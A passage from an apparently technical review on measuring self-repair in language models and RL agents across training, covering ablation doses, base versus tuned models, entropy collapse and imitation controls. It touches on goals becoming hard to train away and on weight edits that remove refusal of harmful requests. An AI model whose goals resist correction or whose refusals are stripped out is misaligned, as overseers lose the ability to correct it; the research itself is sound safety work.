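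| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 (87%) | 100 (55%) | 15 (8%) |

By step 8,000, Pythia-1.4B already responded to a push in the right direction on 80 per cent of its failures. The later growth in probe-guided repair therefore probably comes mostly from the probe pointing to the right answer more often.

The intervention's effect on accuracy across all trials, including those that the model got right on its own, also rose during pretraining. At step 8,000, the intervention lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 0.255 to 0.238. Over 400 trials, it repaired 56 wrong answers and spoiled about 63 right ones. At step 143,000, it raised accuracy from 0.323 to 0.753, repairing 174 answers and spoiling about two. In a separate set of trials, the probe was right on 23 per cent of the model's errors at step 8,000 and on 83 per cent at step 143,000.

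Ravulapalli and Chadha are more cautious. Their saved results do not record whether the probe was right on each trial, so they cannot tell whether repair grew because the target improved or because the network became more responsive. In Pythia-6.9B, repair with the oracle target also grew a lot after step 8,000, so a better probe is unlikely to be the whole explanation for that model.

The chosen layer also changes between checkpoints, so part of the rise could come from intervening at a different depth. A second implementation for Pythia-1.4B kept the layer fixed, and the probe's accuracy still rose from 0.261 to 0.972. This check did not include the intervention, so it supports only the rise in probe accuracy.

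In the study, measured "repair" rose from 2 to 67 per cent during ordinary next-token training, but much of the rise may reflect better measurement rather than more repair. Other repair curves could have the same problem.

### When the heads appear

Self-repair needs at least two parts, one that does a job and another that responds when the first goes missing. The most detailed record of when such parts appear comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of pretraining on four simple tasks:

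- identifying the person who receives something, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary
- choosing the pronoun that fits a name
- completing a year so that a war ends after it begins
- matching a verb to its subject

They tested the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they also searched each checkpoint for the task's circuit, the smallest set of connections that keeps at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

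How well the models do the first task depends largely on name-mover heads, which copy the right name into the answer. These heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, during or just before the rise in performance. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that earlier layers predict if it is already in the text, appeared over the same period but at varying speeds and strengths. Both types were therefore present within the first 3 per cent of training.

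These dates matter because *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced self-repair in GPT-2 Small to two kinds of head. When researchers ablate the name movers, backup heads take over some of the lost work by paying more attention to the right name and copying it more, while copy suppression heads pay less attention to it and suppress it less. It is unclear how far this carries over to Pythia, where Tigges and colleagues found that the suppression heads mostly help by pushing down the wrong name.

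Tigges and colleagues did not measure backup behaviour. They thought it plausible that self-repair helps keep performance steady while individual heads change, and left the question to future work. Their method would also tend to miss backups, which may do little until the main heads are gone. In their detailed analysis of the name task, they kept a head only if it scored above 10 per cent on a test of its function and if ablating it in an otherwise intact model hurt performance. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ranking GPT-2 Small's heads by their effect in the intact model separated eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their effect grew once the main name movers were gone scored 0.94.

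### Why backups may accumulate

Repair is likely to rise as a model learns. At the start of training, no head copies names, so there is no name copying to repair and no head that could repair it. Backups become possible once several heads have learned to copy names. Counterweights have nothing to oppose until earlier layers make predictions, and as those predictions strengthen, removing their source lifts more suppression.

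Similar reasoning applies to model size. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models have larger circuits for the same task, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. They attribute this to more heads taking on the same role, rather than each head becoming more specialised. Heads that share a role are potential backups for each other, so larger models could show more compensation without having more robust goals.

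It is less clear whether backups accumulate during training. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit size within a single model sometimes stayed stable and sometimes fluctuated a lot, with no pattern they could identify. Circuit size is also a poor measure of how many backups exist, because a search in the intact model easily misses them.

### A head's label can expire

Tigges and colleagues found that attention heads in Pythia-160M changed roles during training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series such as the days of the week, lost that role near the end of training as another head, in layer 11, took on more of it. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall, but this was replacement through further training rather than self-repair.

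The models' method for solving the name task stayed stable. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step came from the expected types of head. Name movers and copy suppression heads together accounted for more than 70 per cent of the heads' direct effect on the answer, and the scores for the earlier steps were generally above 50 per cent. These shares did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

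If a researcher labels a head as a goal component at the last checkpoint and then measures its repair at every earlier one, the early part of the curve may be meaningless. Before the head took on its role, its direct effect on the task may have been close to zero, and dividing by such a small number gives extreme repair fractions. Any rise in the curve could simply mark when the head acquired its function.

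Labelling heads at an early checkpoint causes the opposite problem, because a head may later stop doing the job. It is better to apply the same functional test at every checkpoint and ablate all the heads that pass it. This keeps the function constant while the heads change. The ablated heads may then sit at different depths at different checkpoints, which can itself change the amount of repair, so the curve should come with a record of their depths.

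Labels for directions in a network's internal state also go out of date, including during reinforcement learning. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested a probe on checkpoints of a model that was learning to code from rewards. Without retraining, the probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When they retrained the probe at each checkpoint, its accuracy fell only to 0.792, so roughly half of the apparent loss came from using an old probe on a changed network.

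A label also does not transfer from one training run to another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, trained with different random seeds. These heads consistently appeared after about 2 billion tokens, but their position varied. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Comparing heads at the same position in an agent and its control model would therefore make little sense, even if the two share an architecture.

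Trott also found that this type of attention appeared slightly earlier, grew faster and peaked higher in larger models. He measured where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the output, but the result is another example of a specialised component strengthening with scale for reasons unrelated to goals.

### How much training runs differ

All the checkpoint curves for Pythia-1.4B and 6.9B come from a single training run per model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much another run might differ. It adds training runs with nine new seeds for each of the five smallest Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs including the originals. The seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the data.

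Most runs of the same size followed similar trajectories. Only two of the 50 were outliers, both with 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy dropped suddenly. If a researcher had used one of these runs as a control, a difference between it and a reward-trained agent could have been due only to the control's instability.

From about step 10,000 onwards, even normal runs that differed only in their seed had an agreement of about 0.5 on individual multiple-choice answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models can therefore have the same average accuracy while getting different questions right.

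Timing also varied. Van der Wal and colleagues used weight statistics to divide each run into phases. In the 160-million-parameter models, the second transition came at about step 18,000, with a standard deviation of 800 steps between seeds. In the 410-million-parameter models, it came at about step 35,000, with a standard deviation of 24,100 steps, even without the two outliers. An agent and a control compared at the same training step could therefore be at different stages of development.

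PolyPythias did not measure self-repair, so it is unknown how much repair curves vary between seeds in ordinary language models. Results from the toy models of Rohweder and colleagues suggest that the variation may be large. At the end of training, compensation by individual heads was higher on the language with topics by an average of 1.82 standard deviations of the difference between paired runs. The standard deviation across seeds was therefore about 55 per cent of the average difference, which is a lot for such small networks and controlled data.

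In the earlier example, the agent's repair fraction rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and the comparison model's rose from 0.2 to 0.45. Suppose the rise varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is also invented. With one run of each, the standard error of the gap is about 0.07, larger than the 0.05 gap. With ten runs of each, it falls to about 0.02, and the gap starts to be distinguishable from variation between seeds.

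## Base and instruction-tuned models: when raw and relative repair disagree

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. This post-training often includes reinforcement learning, so a base model and its instruction-tuned version resemble two checkpoints of a reward-trained agent more closely than two pretraining checkpoints do.

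Ahmad and colleagues compared four such pairs of models. After post-training, most of the downstream units they featured responded more strongly to damage, but in the three pairs with published shares, the units compensated for a smaller share of the damage. Whether compensation rose therefore depends on whether one reports the amount or the share. Choosing between these measures requires knowing how the researchers caused the damage and what they counted as a response.

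### The true-or-false task

The prompt contains a statement, a question about whether it is true or false, and then "Answer:", so the next token is the verdict. The true statements come from Known-Facts, a collection of about 1,200 facts. Ahmad and colleagues paired each with a false version, made by replacing only the answer with another of the same type, such as one sport with another.

They scored each verdict by its margin, the average logit of the correct answer's spellings ("True", "true" and so on) minus the average logit of the wrong answer's spellings. They kept only pairs for which the intact model judged both statements correctly.

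The core neurons, one or two in each instruction-tuned model, carried 53 to 57 per cent of the margin. Ahmad and colleagues then listed later units that might respond when the core is disturbed. Most were single neurons, and some were parts of attention heads. Their output weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong" in some language. They drew up the list from the weights alone, so they could not favour units that happened to respond. The list contains 81 units that the core can influence.

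### A dose instead of a deletion

Instead of deleting the core's signal, Ahmad and colleagues turned it down in steps. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement being judged and a′ its activation on the opposite statement. The midpoint and the contrast are

m = (a + a′) / 2  and  Δ = a′ − a

and the researchers set the neuron to

m − (dose / 2) × Δ

A dose of +1 gives a, so the neuron is intact. A dose of 0 gives the midpoint, which no longer distinguishes the two statements. A dose of −1 gives a′, which inverts the signal, as if the model were reading the opposite statement. The experiment used doses down to −7, which push the activation far beyond any that the statements produce.

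At each dose, they measured how much a later unit contributes to the correct verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the opposite statement, taken with the core disturbed at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. This drop, E, is positive if the unit supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. Unlike a direct effect, E includes the unit's influence through later layers.

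Between +1 and −1, the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the unit's contribution once the core's signal is gone, and the slope γ measures how much of that signal reaches the verdict through the unit. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on and so contributes less when the signal weakens. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes more when the signal weakens.

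For one neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40. The line gives these contributions:

| Dose | State of the core's signal | Contribution to the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Intact | −0.79 |
| 0 | Removed | −0.39 |
| −1 | Inverted | +0.01 |

Removing the signal raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40. This would count as compensation in an ablation study, although the neuron still opposes the correct answer. It opposes the answer less because part of its opposition was a response to the core. At stronger doses, the signal is inverted, so the same neuron clearly supports the correct answer by opposing the signal.

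Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope that reliably differed from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold after correction for multiple tests. The ratio of counterweights to relays applies only to this list, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units with recognisable true-or-false words.

A backup component that switches on after damage would contribute a constant amount while the signal weakened, then jump. To test for this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the responses at doses +1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. A slightly curved function fitted considerably better, so the response is smooth but only approximately linear. It levels off beyond −1.

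A second test used heads that other researchers had identified as part of GPT-2 Small's method for the name task. Seven of the ten heads in later layers than the core followed the line, all with negative slopes. Five of them were backup name movers. The copy suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair releases a response that was already present in the intact network. The evidence is good for the units they measured, but they acknowledge that other units may be idle in the intact network and activate only after damage. Still, the result changes how one should read a rising curve. Compensation can grow because counterweights have grown. In that case the intact network also opposes its own signal more strongly, which is not what people usually mean when they claim that a goal has become robust.

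### The same ablation can deliver a different dose

Ordinary ablation also sets a component to some value v, so it has a place on the dose axis:

dose = 2 × (m − v) / Δ

The experimenter chooses v, but m and Δ depend on the network and the prompts. The dose therefore varies from prompt to prompt and differs systematically across the three usual ablations.

| Ablation | Value of v | Dose it delivers |
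|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2m/Δ, which is 0 only if the midpoint happens to be 0 |
| Mean | The average activation | About 0 on average over a balanced set of prompts, but as large as 5.1 in either direction on single pairs |
| Resample, from a balanced set of true and false statements | The activation on a random statement | Near +1 or near −1, depending on the draw |

Under resample ablation, a replacement from a statement of the same kind barely changes the signal, while one from a statement of the opposite kind inverts it. This difference could be one reason single replacements were so noisy in the Hydra experiment. Averaging over many replacements hides it.

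The dose can also drift between checkpoints. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a core neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and −3 on false ones. The midpoint is 0, so zero ablation gives a dose of 0. Further training then raises both activations by 1.5, to 4.5 and −1.5. The neuron still separates the statements equally well, but zero ablation on a true statement now gives a dose of 2 × 1.5 / (−6) = −0.5. A counterweight with a slope of −0.4 contributes 0.4 more after ablation at the early checkpoint and 0.6 more at the later one. Measured compensation therefore rises by half, even though the counterweight responds to the core as strongly as before.

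On false statements, the same shift lowers the response to 0.2, so averaging over equal numbers of true and false statements would cancel the drift. Most ablation studies have no matched opposites to average over.

Mean ablation drifts for another reason. Early in training, a component may hardly distinguish the two kinds of prompt, so Δ is close to zero and small differences between pairs become huge doses. As the component becomes more selective, the doses settle closer to 0. Even within one network, two heads with the same function can differ. In GPT-2 Small, the mean-ablation dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8 per cent of pairs for one name mover and 40 per cent for the other.

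Researchers can avoid the problem by setting the dose themselves at every checkpoint, but this requires pairs of inputs on which the signal points in opposite directions. For the coin-collecting agent, they could pair levels that are identical except that the coin is to the left in one and to the right in the other. They would first have to check that the component distinguishes the two levels.

### Before and after instruction tuning

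To compare instruction-tuned models with base models, Ahmad and colleagues used only pairs of statements that both versions of a model judged correctly. They gave both versions the same plain prompt, without the special formatting that instruction-tuned models normally receive. In the table, the whole verdict margin is the sum of the intact model's margins on true and false statements. The featured unit is the neuron they highlighted most in each model, and its contribution is shown at the strongest dose.

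| Model | Pairs | Whole verdict margin, base → tuned | Featured unit's contribution, base → tuned | Share of erased margin restored, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 240 | 2.0 → 8.4 | 0.09 → 0.28 | Not reported |
| Gemma-2-9B | 535 | 2.8 → 9.8 | 3.79 → 3.97 | 11–13% → 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 470 | 6.2 → 18.9 | 7.15 → 8.74 | 22–27% → 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 423 | 1.8 → 12.4 | 1.65 → 3.00 | 24–25% → 8–11% |

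The absolute responses were usually larger in the instruction-tuned models than in the base models, although two of the other units in Gemma and one in Qwen had slightly larger responses in the base model. But the share of the erased margin that the units restored fell in all three models for which the paper reports it.

Mistral shows how raw repair can rise while relative repair falls. Its whole verdict margin grew about sevenfold, while the contributions of the four units that the paper plots grew about two to six times. The core had more margin to lose, and the loss grew faster than the amount the units made up.

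In an invented example of this disagreement, a component has a direct effect of 0.5 at an early checkpoint, and later layers restore 0.3 of it. At a later checkpoint, the direct effect is 2.0 and later layers restore 1.0.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Self-repair | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Repair fraction | 60% | 50% |
| Loss that remains | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Raw repair more than triples while the repair fraction falls, and the unrepaired loss grows fivefold. A paper could accurately report any of these rows as the trend in compensation, but none of them shows whether the agent still collects the coin. If the margin between the best action and the next one grew from 0.6 to 5, the agent would choose the same action after the damage at both checkpoints, with more margin left at the later one.

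The percentages for the real models are not repair fractions, because they divide by the margin that the disturbance erased rather than by a direct effect. They also appear to be averages per unit. In tuned Gemma, the paper reports an average rise in contribution of 0.43 per unit at full inversion and 0.89 at the strongest dose. The disturbance erased about 5.1 and 16.6 of the margin at these doses, so the average unit restored 8 and 5 per cent, close to the reported range of 6 to 9. At full inversion, a single Gemma neuron restored 17 per cent of the erased margin on true statements and 25 per cent on false ones. The percentages are useful for comparing a base model with its tuned version, but they do not measure the network's total repair and can't be compared with the 70 per cent from Chinchilla.

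The study is a preprint covering one task at one answer token. Its two endpoints don't show the path between them, which could have included a rise followed by a fall. Post-training mixes supervised examples with preference training, so reinforcement learning alone may not be responsible for the change. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the featured units from those that responded in the tuned models, which makes absolute responses more likely to look larger there. The falling share is more convincing in this respect, because this selection would push the share up.

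The comparison does establish that the components and their responses were mostly in place before any post-training. All 11 Gemma units that opposed the verdict in both intact versions switched to supporting it in both at strong enough doses. Someone looking only at the tuned models might have credited post-training with creating this compensation.

### Dividing by the lost effect

The compensation curve has to be corrected for capability growth, and the simplest correction is the repair fraction, which divides raw repair by the lost effect. If training multiplied every contribution to the logits by the same factor, raw repair would grow by that factor while the fraction stayed the same, so the correction is exact for uniform growth.

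Growth in Mistral was not uniform, and in that case the repair fraction can change even if the downstream response stays the same, because its denominator is the component's direct effect. In an invented example, later layers add 0.3 to the logit at every checkpoint whenever a goal component is missing. If the component's direct effect grows from 0.5 to 1.0, the repair fraction falls from 60 to 30 per cent. If the work instead spreads over more heads and this component's direct effect shrinks to 0.4, the fraction rises to 75 per cent.

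Dividing also does not remove the effect of confidence that comes from elsewhere in the network. In the earlier normalisation example, the repair fraction rose by about half only because the correct token's logit had grown. Reports should therefore always give a fraction's numerator and denominator alongside it. If the fraction changes only because the denominator did, a fall is not evidence that the network has become worse at compensating, and a rise is not evidence of a more robust goal.

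### Comparing slopes at equal dose

Comparing γ across checkpoints removes the drift caused by uncontrolled doses. Measuring several doses also shows whether a unit responds in proportion to the lost signal or switches on after damage, which a single ablation cannot show.

But an equal dose is not an equal disturbance. The unit of dose is the core's own contrast between the two kinds of statement, so if that contrast doubles between checkpoints, the same dose changes the activation twice as much. In the linear range, the slope is roughly a product:

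γ ≈ (core's contrast) × (unit's sensitivity to the core) × (unit's effect on the margin)

Better discrimination by the core raises the first factor, and a general increase in logit scale raises the last. A steeper slope is evidence of a stronger connection between the core and the unit only if the middle factor grew. Researchers could divide by both the contrast and the whole margin, but dividing by the whole margin brings back the problem of a growing denominator.

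The weights offer a partial check. Ahmad and colleagues measured how well each unit's input weights line up with what the core writes into the residual stream. Within each model, this alignment ranked the sizes of the slopes fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. If slopes rose across checkpoints while the alignment stayed the same, a change in scale would be the more likely explanation. However, the alignment does not predict a slope's sign, and it misses connections that run through attention patterns.

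Ahmad and colleagues fitted slopes only for the tuned models, so base and tuned models cannot yet be compared by slope. Fitting a slope also requires a clear pair of opposites and a component whose signal lies along one line between them. A goal such as "collect the coin" may not provide either.

### Matching checkpoints on score or loss

Another approach is to compare only equally capable checkpoints. If a reward-trained agent and its control both collect 70 per cent of the coins, a difference in their repair fractions cannot come from a difference in score. This works only between training runs, because capability usually rises with training within a single run, and matching would leave nothing to compare.

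Models with equal accuracy can also differ greatly in confidence, because accuracy depends only on which answer came out ahead. In the comparison of base and tuned models, both versions had judged every statement correctly, but their margins differed by a factor of three to seven.

Loss is better in this respect because it depends on the probability of the correct answer. It is less useful under reinforcement learning, where an agent may have several good moves and no labelled correct one. One could calculate the loss on ordinary text or recorded games, but an agent can improve at its task while getting worse at predicting such data. Matching on that loss would then pair checkpoints with different task abilities.

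Sometimes no checkpoints can be matched on capability. Suppose the reward-trained agent's saved checkpoints collect 60 to 95 per cent of the coins, while the control never gets beyond 40 per cent. No pair is comparable, and relaxing the criterion until one qualifies would only reintroduce the difference in capability. Saving checkpoints more often early in training would help if the agent passed quickly through the range below 40 per cent, but not if the control had no reason to collect coins at all.

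### Regression on capability

A regression uses all the checkpoints instead of only the matched ones. In its simplest form, it fits

repair fraction = constant + b × task score + c × training step + error

and treats c as the growth that capability does not explain. The difficulty is that score and training step often rise together. The more closely they do, the less information there is for telling their effects apart, and the estimate of c can swing widely with small changes in the data. Checkpoints from one run also resemble their neighbours, so 50 checkpoints provide much less evidence than 50 independent runs would.

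If score and step have no shared range across the runs, the regression still returns a number, but only by extending a fitted line into a region without data. This kind of extrapolation failed for Ahmad and colleagues' dose curves, which were close to straight between +1 and −1 but levelled off beyond that range, so the fitted lines overpredicted the response there.

Regression can also overcorrect. Suppose an agent that holds its goal more firmly also gets a higher score because it is less easily distracted. Removing everything associated with the score would then remove part of the effect under study, so a flat curve after the correction would not show that the goal had no influence. How to combine these corrections depends on which controls are available, but none is safe to use alone.

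### A ceiling that looks like robustness

Some studies measure damage in probabilities or success rates instead of logits. Probabilities cannot go above 1, which makes confident models look robust. For a choice between two tokens with a logit margin d, the probability of the better one is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Mistral's whole verdict margin is 1.8 before tuning and 12.4 after, or about 0.9 and 6.2 per statement. As a rough illustration, we can treat each verdict as a choice between only two tokens and suppose an ablation lowers the margin by 0.5 in both models.

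| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before → after | 0.9 → 0.4 | 6.2 → 5.7 |
| Probability before → after | 71.1% → 59.9% | 99.8% → 99.7% |
| Loss in probability | 11.2 points | 0.1 points |

Both models have the same damage to their logits, and neither has repaired any of it. Measured in probability, though, about 99 per cent of the damage seems to have disappeared in the tuned model. The ceiling effect is even stronger for an agent that always takes its highest-scoring action, because its behaviour does not change until the margin crosses zero.

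A confident agent's behaviour is robust in the sense that it keeps choosing the same action after moderate damage. But this robustness doesn't require compensation, and an agent that had confidently learned "go right" would be just as robust as one that had learned "get the coin". Any result given in probabilities or success rates should therefore include logit margins.

### Reinforcement learning and falling entropy

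Confidence also tends to rise during reinforcement learning itself. The usual measure is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens and 0.06 for a 99-to-1 choice. Reward training raises the probability of whatever did better than average, so it often makes the distribution increasingly concentrated. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps.

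If every step were a choice between two tokens, this fall would correspond to the better token's probability rising from about 95 to 99 per cent and the logit margin from about 3.0 to 4.3. If every contribution had grown in proportion, a raw repair of 0.30 would have become 0.43 without any change in the repair fraction.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic experiment in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Entropy collapsed early in training. The model came to assign higher probabilities to both its correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between the two narrowed, so part of the added confidence was unrelated to whether the answers were correct.

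The fall in entropy was larger on maths prompts than on prompts from other domains. Goal components are likely to be measured on the training task. If comparison components in the same network are measured on other prompts, a difference in compensation could come entirely from the larger rise in confidence on the training task.

Entropy does not have to fall for the score to rise. In one run, Jin and colleagues rewarded entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped, recovered and then fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on a set of competition problems kept improving and ended higher than in the ordinary run. Changing a single limit on how far updates can raise a token's probability made entropy increase. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that GRPO caused entropy to collapse, while two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, tended to preserve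 it.

These results suggest an experiment that could separate the effect of rising confidence from that of other capability gains. Researchers would train the same agent twice on the same reward, once normally and once with its entropy held near the starting level, then compare repair fractions at equal scores. If compensation rose only in the normal run, falling entropy would be the likely cause. Nobody seems to have measured self-repair in such a pair of runs.

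Without an intervention of this kind, a regression may not separate the effects of confidence and capability. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance rose predictably as entropy fell. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the relationship depended heavily on the task. The rank correlation between entropy and average score was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, 0.09 on one set of maths problems and 0.63 on a test of following instructions. If one treats these as ordinary correlations, including both variables in a regression would make the standard errors of their coefficients about 2.2 times as large on the coding benchmark as if the variables were unrelated, but would barely change them on the maths problems.

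*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for low entropy and never checks its answers against correct ones. If this improves reasoning, as the title claims, confidence and task score can both rise without any reward for correct answers. A high score would then be weak evidence of what the training rewarded.

Instruction-tuned models are also more confident than base models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 using the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens that remain plausible at each step. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which uses the same measure, reports that tuning typically reduces it by a factor of two to five. At the first positions of the answer, the reduction can be tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Ahmad and colleagues read their verdicts at the first position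 of the answer, so tuned models should show larger margins there.

Reinforcement learning alone can't explain this narrowing. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on example answers already selects the narrower range of outputs, and that later preference training stays within it. Some of the narrowing does not require new weights. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a base model's branching factor dropped quickly when the model was given a short opening in the style of a tuned model. This suggests an easy control for the base-versus-tuned comparison, which is to measure the base model's repair with and without such an opening. Any difference would have to come from the prompt, since the weights would be the same.

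Low entropy can also make a model stable in a way that someone might mistake for a robust goal. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes how a model whose entropy approaches zero becomes resistant to further training. It samples almost the same answer every time, so the reward has little variation to act on. This could make a goal harder to train away at successive checkpoints, and an experimenter would need to restore the entropy before concluding that the goal itself was robust.

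## The same task learned from reward and from imitation

Reward training changes an agent's behaviour, its confidence and the situations it meets all at once, so any of these changes could explain a rise in the repair fraction over the same checkpoints. The imitation arm uses a supervised copy of the agent to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the behaviour it produced.

No published study seems to have measured self-repair in both an agent and such a copy. The nearest experiments compare the weights of agents and their copies, how far researchers can prune each kind of network, or how fine-tuning changes a language model's internal circuits. None answers the question about compensation, but they show how hard it is to match the two arms and what else could cause a difference between them.

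### What the copy has to share

Researchers would record the situations the coin-collecting agent meets and the actions it takes, then train the copy on these records with supervised learning. The copy should match the agent in five respects.

| What researchers match | What the match rules out as the cause of a gap |
|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Different normalisation or dropout, or a different number of later layers that could compensate |
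| Starting weights | Different luck in the initial weights, or different compensation inherited from pretraining |
| Training data | Practice on different situations |
| Number of updates | Effects of longer training, such as larger weights |
| Task score | Different capability |

If the agent is a language model, the copy has to start from the same checkpoint as the agent, before any reward training. A copy that started from the finished agent would inherit its circuits, including any that reward training built. As with different training runs, researchers should identify the goal components separately in each network.

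The copy should also learn the agent's full action probabilities, not just its most likely action. Suppose a hypothetical agent goes left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent. A copy trained on these probabilities settles at a logit margin of about 0.85, while a copy trained only on the label "left" keeps raising its margin for as long as training continues. Larger logits inflate measured repair through normalisation, so the second copy could appear to compensate more only because of its training labels.

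Interpreting a rise across checkpoints requires a matching copy of the agent at each one. Copying only the finished agent gives a match only at the end of training, because a half-trained copy may not behave like a half-trained agent. Midway through training, for example, the agent may have been wandering towards walls while the copy was already making clumsy attempts at the final route. One possible design, which nobody seems to have tried for this purpose, is to record the agent's behaviour at each saved checkpoint and continue training the copy on it. The two networks would then go through similar stages, and researchers could compare them at each one.

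### Matches that conflict

Matching everything at once is usually impossible. Matching the data can leave the scores unmatched, because a copy that agrees with the agent on recorded games may still play badly. As *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes, the copy meets situations that the records do not cover, acts poorly in them, and drifts further from anything it has practised. If a copy errs on 1 per cent of moves and a level takes 100 moves, it has a 37 per cent chance of finishing without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The agent may recover from the same mistakes because it made them often during its own training.

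On-policy distillation avoids most of this drift. The copy plays the game itself, and the agent provides its action probabilities for each situation the copy reaches. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a standard stage of language-model training, often used to transfer the gains of a reward-trained model to a student that starts from the same checkpoint. The drawback is that the copy now practises on its own situations instead of the agent's, so its training data match the agent's less closely, even though its scores match better.

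Matching the copy and the agent on score also makes it hard to match them on number of updates. The copy receives a target for every move, while the agent may receive a single reward at the end of a level, so the copy will often reach a given score in fewer updates. Researchers can stop training the copy at that score, in which case the agent will have had more updates, or continue until the updates are equal, which may leave the copy more capable or more confident than the agent.

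A supervised model sometimes never reaches the reward-trained model's score. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence, either by rewarding correct answers or by supervised training. Both methods used the same pool of tasks, the same answer format and the same method of adapting the weights. Over 11 new tasks, reward training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B by 5.91 points, while supervised training lowered it by 0.41. On a second model, the changes were +3.77 and −0.42. The supervised models imitated synthetic explanations rather than the reward-trained model's own answers, so they were not imitation arms in the sense used here. Imitating the reward-trained model would probably narrow the gap, but the result shows that training on the same pool of tasks can leave a large difference in capability.

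Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five language models so that they stopped refusing harmful requests or gave shorter answers. They then trained the edited models further. Supervised tuning restored much of the lost refusal, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) restored almost none. Because the comparison is poorly matched, this result could misleadingly suggest that supervised training repairs damaged behaviour and reward training does not.

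Glass and colleagues warn against this reading. The supervised runs lasted 1,024 steps and used data that included some written-out refusals, so the models learned refusal directly. The RLHF runs lasted about 420 steps and used only the prompts from a different dataset, so the models learned refusal indirectly, from the scores of their own answers. Any of these differences could explain the result. The recovery also happened through further training, so it is not compensation within a forward pass. The weight edits stayed almost entirely in place even when the behaviour returned.

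As a control, Glass and colleagues also put unedited models through the same training, to show what the training does when there is no damage to recover from. In one model, supervised tuning returned the edited version's refusal rate to its original level, but it also raised refusal in the unedited version, so the edited version remained well below the unedited one. Comparing only with the original rate would have made the recovery look complete. Similarly, a repair curve needs the intact scores of both networks at every checkpoint, because undamaged performance can change too.

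When researchers can't match everything at once, they should usually put equal task score first. A gap in score makes any comparison of repair hard to interpret, whereas they can check the effect of extra updates by training the copy further and measuring its repair again. To check the effect of the data, they could train one copy on recorded games and another on games it plays itself. If the same difference in compensation appears against both copies, the choice of data alone is unlikely to explain it.

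### Matched pairs in control tasks

The closest match comes from robotics. In *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small networks that control a simulated humanoid robot. For each of three motions, they took 50 of these agents and trained a copy of each on recordings of its behaviour, with no reward and no access to the environment. Each copy had the same architecture and inputs as the original agent and started from the same initial weights.

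| Motion | Success rate, agent → copy | Failure rate, agent → copy |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 99.94% → 99.79% | 0.06% → 0.21% |
| Dancing | 99.73% → 99.48% | 0.27% → 0.52% |
| Spin kick | 99.72% → 99.19% | 0.28% → 0.81% |

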